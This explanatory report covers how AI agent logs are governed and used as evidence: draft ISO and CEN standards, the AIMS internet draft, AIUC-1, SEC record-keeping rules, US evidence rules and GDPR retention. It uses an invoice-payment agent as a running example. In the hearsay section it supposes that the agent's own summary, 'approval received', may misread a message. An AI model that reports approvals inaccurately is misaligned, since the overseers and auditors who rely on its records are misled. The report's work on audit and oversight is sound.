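Two technical standards are supposed to add the detail missing from Article 12. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Following the standard is voluntary, and a company can show compliance in other ways.

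ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage in September 2026, according to Zhao. National standards bodies had voted on an earlier version between November 2025 and February 2026, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) presents part of that version. CEN, a European standards organisation, expects to publish the European edition in June 2027.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The table lists some provisions of the 2025 draft.

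| Verb | Provision |
|---|---|
| Shall | Select the events to log according to risk; generate logs that represent those events accurately; identify the requirements for protecting integrity and confidentiality |
| Should | Timestamp entries; keep them in the order of the events, where feasible |
| Can | Include checks that log data is accurate, complete and free of tampering |

The draft gives screenshots as an example of a log entry, so it is relevant to screen recordings as well as text. It also requires the provider's documentation to justify the accuracy of any timestamps and specify how the system handles failures, such as running out of log memory. The timestamp justification would help an auditor of the invoice run, who has to compare the harness's clock with the bank's.

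The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is at an earlier stage. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027, which would leave providers about six months before the Annex III duties begin.

Several of its provisions would help an auditor. It defines an "event" to include an expected change that doesn't occur, so a missing approval could count as one. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must also set a retention period long enough for someone to identify and attribute the harm, which could be much longer than six months.

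Two definitions in the draft standard could mislead a buyer. It defines "integrity" as accuracy and completeness, which is far more than the absence of later changes. A vendor might use a hash chain to prove that nobody has edited its log, then advertise "integrity" in the standard's broader sense. "Traceability" means that an authority or the provider can verify from the logs that the system worked as the marketed version should, within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without showing whether the deployer followed its own approval policy.

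### An internet draft and a private certificate

The clearest requirement for tamper evidence comes from AIMS (AI Identity Management System), a September 2026 draft from an IETF working group on how to identify and authorise agents. Zhao reports that the draft requires audit records to be tamper-evident. The draft has no legal force, so the requirement applies only to those who choose to implement it, and the working group can still change it.

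AIMS also sets seven minimum fields for an audit record. They include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. For step 5 of the invoice run, a record with only these fields could show that the agent asked to submit a payment but omit the payee and the €8,400 amount. The firm would have to add those details.

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, and companies can seek certification under it. Kuan said in *halo-record* that it now requires tamper-evident logging while an agent runs, and that insurers are starting to ask about such logging. He develops logging software and stands to gain from this demand, so a buyer should check the current requirements and the scope of any certificate before relying on them.

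| Kind of rule | Example | Who must follow it | What it requires of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from the dates above | Automatic recording for three purposes; usually at least six months' retention |
| Draft standard | ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | Nobody yet, and following them will be voluntary | Events chosen according to risk; documented protection and retention |
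| Internet-Draft | AIMS | Anyone who claims to implement it | Tamper-evident records with seven minimum fields |
| Private certification | AIUC-1 | Companies that want the certificate | Tamper-evident logging, according to Kuan |

### A stricter model from US securities law

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities, keep their records. From 1997 it required them to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase, often called WORM ("write once, read many"). In 2022 the SEC added an alternative, so a firm can now choose between two methods:

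- **Write-once storage:** the system prevents anyone from changing or erasing a record until its retention period ends.
- **Audit trail:** the system allows changes but records every modification and deletion, the time, and the identity of any person who made it. It must also be possible to re-create the original record.

A hash chain alone meets neither condition, because it can show that an entry was changed but can't restore the original or identify who changed it. To meet the SEC's audit-trail option, the firm would also need to keep every earlier version and record who made each edit.

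The rule also requires automatic checks on the storage process, a backup or equivalent redundancy, and the ability to export records in both human-readable and machine-readable formats. Most records must be kept for three or six years, much longer than the AI Act's minimum.

A companion rule, 17a-3, lists the records that a broker-dealer must create. For a customer's order, these include its terms, the account, the times of receipt and entry, and the execution price. This level of detail is the biggest difference from Article 12, which sets out the purposes of logging but mostly doesn't specify what the logs must contain. An equivalent rule for payment agents would require records of the approver, payee, invoice number and amount.

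The manufacturer could use the SEC's rules as a model, although they don't apply to it. But the rules don't solve the problem of false entries, because write-once storage preserves false entries along with true ones.

### How a US court would treat an agent's log

Suppose the manufacturer is in a dispute with an insurer in US federal court. The insurer denies that anyone approved the payment for invoice 4471, and the manufacturer offers its log as evidence. The Federal Rules of Evidence contain no special rule for agent logs, so the court would apply the general ones.

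The firm must first authenticate the log. Rule 901 sets a fairly low standard for this, requiring enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the firm claims it is. An engineer could describe how the harness records each step and show that the process produces accurate results. The insurer could still argue that the log is unreliable, and the jury would decide how much weight to give it.

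Since December 2017, a written certification from a qualified person can take the place of a live witness on this point, provided the other side gets notice and a fair chance to challenge it. Two provisions matter here:

- **Rule 902(13)** covers a record generated by an electronic process or system that produces accurate results. The engineer could use it for the original log.
- **Rule 902(14)** covers data copied from a device or file, if a process of digital identification authenticates the copy. In practice, this usually means comparing hashes. The engineer could use it for the copy that the firm gives the court.

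A matching hash shows only that the copy is identical to the file the engineer copied, and the firm could have rewritten that file earlier. A checkpoint held by the bank would be much stronger evidence that October's entries were original. The insurer can still raise other objections after a valid certification, including hearsay.

### Why hearsay rules fit machine output badly

Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the current trial or hearing, offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. But under Rule 801, only a person can make a statement, so output that a machine generates by itself is usually not hearsay.

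In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a defendant disputed which side of the Mexican border he had been on when agents arrested him. The prosecution used a Google Earth image with a marker at GPS coordinates that an agent had recorded. The appeals court held that the marker and its label were not hearsay, because the program had placed them automatically. They would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labeled the marker. The court treated the possibility of machine error as a question of authentication.

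An agent's log contains both machine output and people's statements, so a court might have to consider each entry separately. The table shows how the general rules would probably apply.

| Entry | Source | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The portal returned an error at a stated time | Software | Not hearsay |
| The finance manager's message that she has approved the payment | A person | Hearsay if the firm offers it to prove that she approved the payment in the portal |
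| The toolmaker's invoice for €8,400 | A person or firm | Hearsay if offered to prove what the toolmaker supplied |
| The agent's own summary, "approval received" | An AI model | Unclear |

The agent's summary is the hardest record to fit within the rules. If an employee had written it, it would be hearsay, and the insurer could ask to question them. Because a model wrote it, it may not count as a "statement", although the model can misread a message as an employee can. A court might also treat the summary as a second-hand report of what the finance manager wrote, and her original message would then still raise a hearsay problem. The insurer's best response may be to challenge authentication by arguing that the model doesn't reliably produce accurate summaries.

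The business-records exception in Rule 803(6) allows a record of an event as evidence, even though it is hearsay, if someone with knowledge made it, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. The business must have kept the record in the course of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. The opponent can have the record excluded by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.

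The bank's approval register fits this exception well because people enter approvals there as a routine part of their work. The phrase "someone with knowledge" fits an AI model awkwardly. The exception doesn't automatically cover outsiders' statements inside a log, such as a claim in the toolmaker's email, because the toolmaker wasn't keeping records for the manufacturer.

Courts also consider whether a record was made routinely. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court rejected a railway's accident report because its main use was in litigation rather than in running trains. By the same reasoning, a log that the harness writes for every invoice is more likely to be admitted than a review that the firm orders after a dispute begins.

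If the insurer offers the log against the manufacturer, hearsay is less of an obstacle, because under Rule 801 a party's own statements are not hearsay when an opponent uses them against it. A firm's logs are therefore likely to be easier to use against it than in its favour.

### Proposed Rule 707

The federal courts' rules committee has considered a rule for machine-generated evidence. Proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers, without an expert witness, machine output that would require an expert if a person testified to it. The court could then admit the output only if it met Rule 702's standards for expert testimony, which require sufficient facts or data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments.

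The judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and comments closed in February 2026. It is not in force and, on the usual timetable, could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

The proposal would probably affect scores more than logs. A log entry showing that the portal accepted €8,400 records an event, and nobody needs expertise to testify to it. An AI judge's score of 0.90 for the run is closer to an expert opinion. To defend that score, the firm would need the full score record, including the judge's error rates.

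### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

Even a firm with no duty to log must comply with privacy law if its logs contain personal data. The European Union confirmed in its July amendments that the AI Act generally leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) unaffected. Under the GDPR, an organisation may collect and use only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only for a limited time. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, but it can refuse where it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to handle legal claims.

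The manufacturer can't cite the AI Act as its legal obligation to keep October's logs, because the Act doesn't require those logs. Tax or accounting law may require it to keep the invoice itself, but that doesn't justify keeping six minutes of screen video with a stranger's email in view. The firm should decide what each record is for and set separate periods:

| Record | Suggested period | Reason |
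|---|---|---|
| Approver, payee, invoice number, amount and times | Until nobody can reasonably audit or dispute the payment | These fields settle the payment claim |
| Screen video and full emails | Shorter, unless a run is under review | They contain much more personal data than the claim needs |
| Hashes and checkpoints | As long as the entries they protect | They show whether the remaining entries have changed |

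When a retention period ends, the firm can delete the content and its keys while leaving the chain intact, as long as no copy remains elsewhere. It should write its retention schedule before an audit begins, so that routine deletion doesn't look like concealment. If the firm expects a lawsuit in the United States, it must stop deleting relevant records, and a court can penalise it for failing to take reasonable steps to preserve them.

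Keeping a high-risk system's logs for only six months may not be enough to protect its provider. The European Union's AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems directly, has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. A provider that deletes its logs after six months could face an investigation three years later with no way to show what its system did.

### Who can demand the records

A retention duty helps an outside auditor only if somebody can make the company hand over the records. In July, the European Union gave the AI Office powers to do this. The office can order a company to keep data, enter its premises, copy its records, seal them during an inspection and question its staff. It can also appoint independent auditors. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can face a fine.

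These powers would have addressed the main weakness of the METR and Redwood investigation, which was that OpenAI selected and retrieved the transcripts. But they cover only some systems, chiefly those whose provider also developed the underlying model and those in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others. The AI Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, so a customer with a payment dispute can't rely on the Office to obtain the log. An order to keep data can't recover records the company has already deleted.

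If a company voluntarily hires an outside auditor, the terms of the engagement determine the auditor's access. The terms should let the auditor retrieve logs directly, choose which runs to examine and obtain matching records from outside the company. They should also require the company to stop deleting relevant logs as soon as it signs.
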